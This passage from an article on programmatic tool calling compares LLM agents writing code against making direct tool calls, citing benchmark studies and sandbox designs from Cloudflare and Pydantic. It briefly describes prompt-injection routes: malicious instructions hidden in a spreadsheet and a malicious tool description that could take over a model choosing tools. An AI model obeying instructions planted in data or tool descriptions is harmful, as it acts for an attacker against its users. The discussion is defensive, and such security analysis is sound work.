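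Keeping results away from the model can be an advantage when the text is confidential. In Anthropic's example, a program imports contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce by passing them directly from one tool to the other. If the program prints some of them, the harness can replace names and email addresses with placeholders so the model never sees the real ones. Malicious instructions in the spreadsheet would also stay out of the model's context unless the program printed them.

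### Have models seen more code than tool calls?

Programmatic calling saves tokens, and Varda and Pai argue in *Code Mode* that models are also better at writing code than at calling tools. Cloudflare's Code Mode converts MCP tools into TypeScript functions and gives the model a single tool that runs programs. Cloudflare published the article and sells the platform that runs the code.

A model marks a tool call with special tokens that don't occur in public text, so it can learn to use them only from examples that its developer creates. But it has seen code from millions of open-source projects. Varda and Pai therefore expect a model to handle more tools, and more complicated ones, when the tools look like a programming library. They say their agents did so, but they publish no measurements.

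This argument has at least two problems. The model still has to make a tool call to submit its program, and the program becomes a long piece of text inside that call. The model also has probably never seen the shop's `get_customer` function, even though it knows TypeScript or Python well. Post-training matters too, as the experiments with renamed tools showed, and a model that has practised extensively with tool calls may have little trouble with their format.

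*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, compared Python programs with direct tool calls. It tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with Python programs as with direct calls. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained the most from using Python, at 10.6 points each.

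The other three models did so much worse that the average over all 14 fell from 78.6% to 77.0%:

| Model | Direct calls | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |

These models often wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break, so Python rejected the program. The error arises when a model puts code inside a tool call, which Code Mode still requires. A model's age doesn't reliably predict whether it will do better with programs or direct calls. Patel and colleagues describe the three as older models, but GPT-5.4-mini, one of them, came out seven months after GPT-5, which did better with programs.

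The functions in this test returned their own arguments instead of fetching data, so the test doesn't show whether a program can process real results. When one call depended on another, the model had to supply the missing value from its own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 96.2% on 52 tasks of this kind, but a support agent would have to look up a value such as what a customer paid for an order.

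When a task needed more than about 70 independent calls, Sonnet 5 began to leave some out if it made them directly. The programs it wrote made all 100 calls in the largest test, since a loop makes later calls as reliably as earlier ones.

Programs failed often on TheAgentCompany, where the tools did real work, and this counts against the argument. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to programs because each one combined about two typed calls. If a direct call succeeds 93.3% of the time and failures are independent, two in a row succeed 87% of the time. Only 65.2% of the programs succeeded, so most of the gap remains unexplained. On APEX-Agents, Mak and colleagues measured success rates of 86.2% for programs and 90.9% for direct calls. The same calculation gives 83%, slightly below the programs' actual rate, so combining calls could explain the whole difference.

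### Programs need to know what a tool returns

Some programs may fail because the model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. The program for finding late payments reads a field called `days_late`. If the real field is called `daysOverdue`, the program stops with an error. With a direct call, the model would see the record first and use whatever name it contained.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured how much this matters. Rai, an independent researcher, built a simulated company with 42 tools and gave three open-weight models 119 tasks. The models used either direct MCP calls or Python programs. In one version, the functions came with handwritten descriptions of the data they returned. In another, the model learned only that each function returned a dictionary or a list. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

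| Model | Direct calls | Programs, results described | Programs, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

With the descriptions, programs used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than direct calls. They also solved more tasks, though Gemma's gain is small enough to be due to chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did far worse with programs than with direct calls. Qwen did almost as well without them, perhaps because it was better at inspecting a result and correcting its program (each task allowed up to three runs).

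The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and Rai ran compressed versions of the models without extended reasoning, so the exact numbers may not apply to other agents. But the descriptions had a large effect on Gemma and Nemotron, and the effect remained significant when Rai accounted for the similarity between tasks.

Missing descriptions of tool results are a practical problem for Code Mode. In Varda and Pai's example, the generated TypeScript describes each tool's arguments in detail but says only that the result may contain any fields with any values. Anthropic advises developers to document the format of their tools' results for this reason. Missing descriptions could also explain some of the failures on TheAgentCompany, but Mak and colleagues didn't vary that information.

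Rai also tested whether it helps to have a second model choose a few relevant tools before the main model starts, and found no reliable benefit over programs alone. This step also created a new risk, because a malicious tool description could completely control a general-purpose model prompted to make the choice. A developer who connects typed tools from strangers therefore has to check the descriptions as well as the code.

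### Where the program runs

Programmatic calling needs somewhere to run code written by a model. Anthropic lists this as the method's main disadvantage, since direct calls need no sandbox, resource limits or monitoring for generated code. Anthropic's service runs the program in a container, while Cloudflare and Pydantic, which makes tools for Python developers, use lighter designs.

Cloudflare runs each program in a V8 isolate, which starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. The program can't open network connections and can only call functions on objects that represent the connected MCP servers. Each call goes to a supervisor outside the isolate, which adds any secret key. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic, because a filter has to distinguish legitimate requests from others, and the model can't reliably predict which ones the filter will block.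 Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* explains that a developer without a sandbox can use a server that runs the programs itself.

Pydantic's Monty is a small Python interpreter written in Rust, which Hopper (2026), in *Pydantic Monty*, presents as a way to avoid both slow containers and blind trust in generated code. It runs inside the harness's own process. A program can't reach files, environment variables or the network unless the developer provides a function or a folder for that purpose. Pydantic's *Monty* gives these times for starting a sandbox and running code in it:

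| Environment | Start | Run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, on the same machine | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Docker, on the same machine | 195 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms |
| A remote sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 1,900 ms |

These are the vendor's own measurements. As with the look-alike shells, the difference matters mainly to companies that run very many short programs.

Monty has the same weakness as a look-alike `grep`, in that a model may write code that works in ordinary Python but fails in Monty. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* still labels the interpreter experimental. Monty also depends on its own code for isolation, so a flaw like the one in isolated-vm could put the harness at risk.

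Mak and colleagues recommend programmatic calling where company rules limit an agent to an approved set of tools. A restricted runtime can't prevent misuse of those tools, so the approved set still has to exclude dangerous combinations.

Monty may eventually make it easier to combine human approval with programs. Pydantic describes it as "snapshotable", meaning that a developer can save a paused program and resume it later. A program that pauses in the evening for approval of a refund could then continue the next morning, without keeping a container open or exceeding a four-minute limit.
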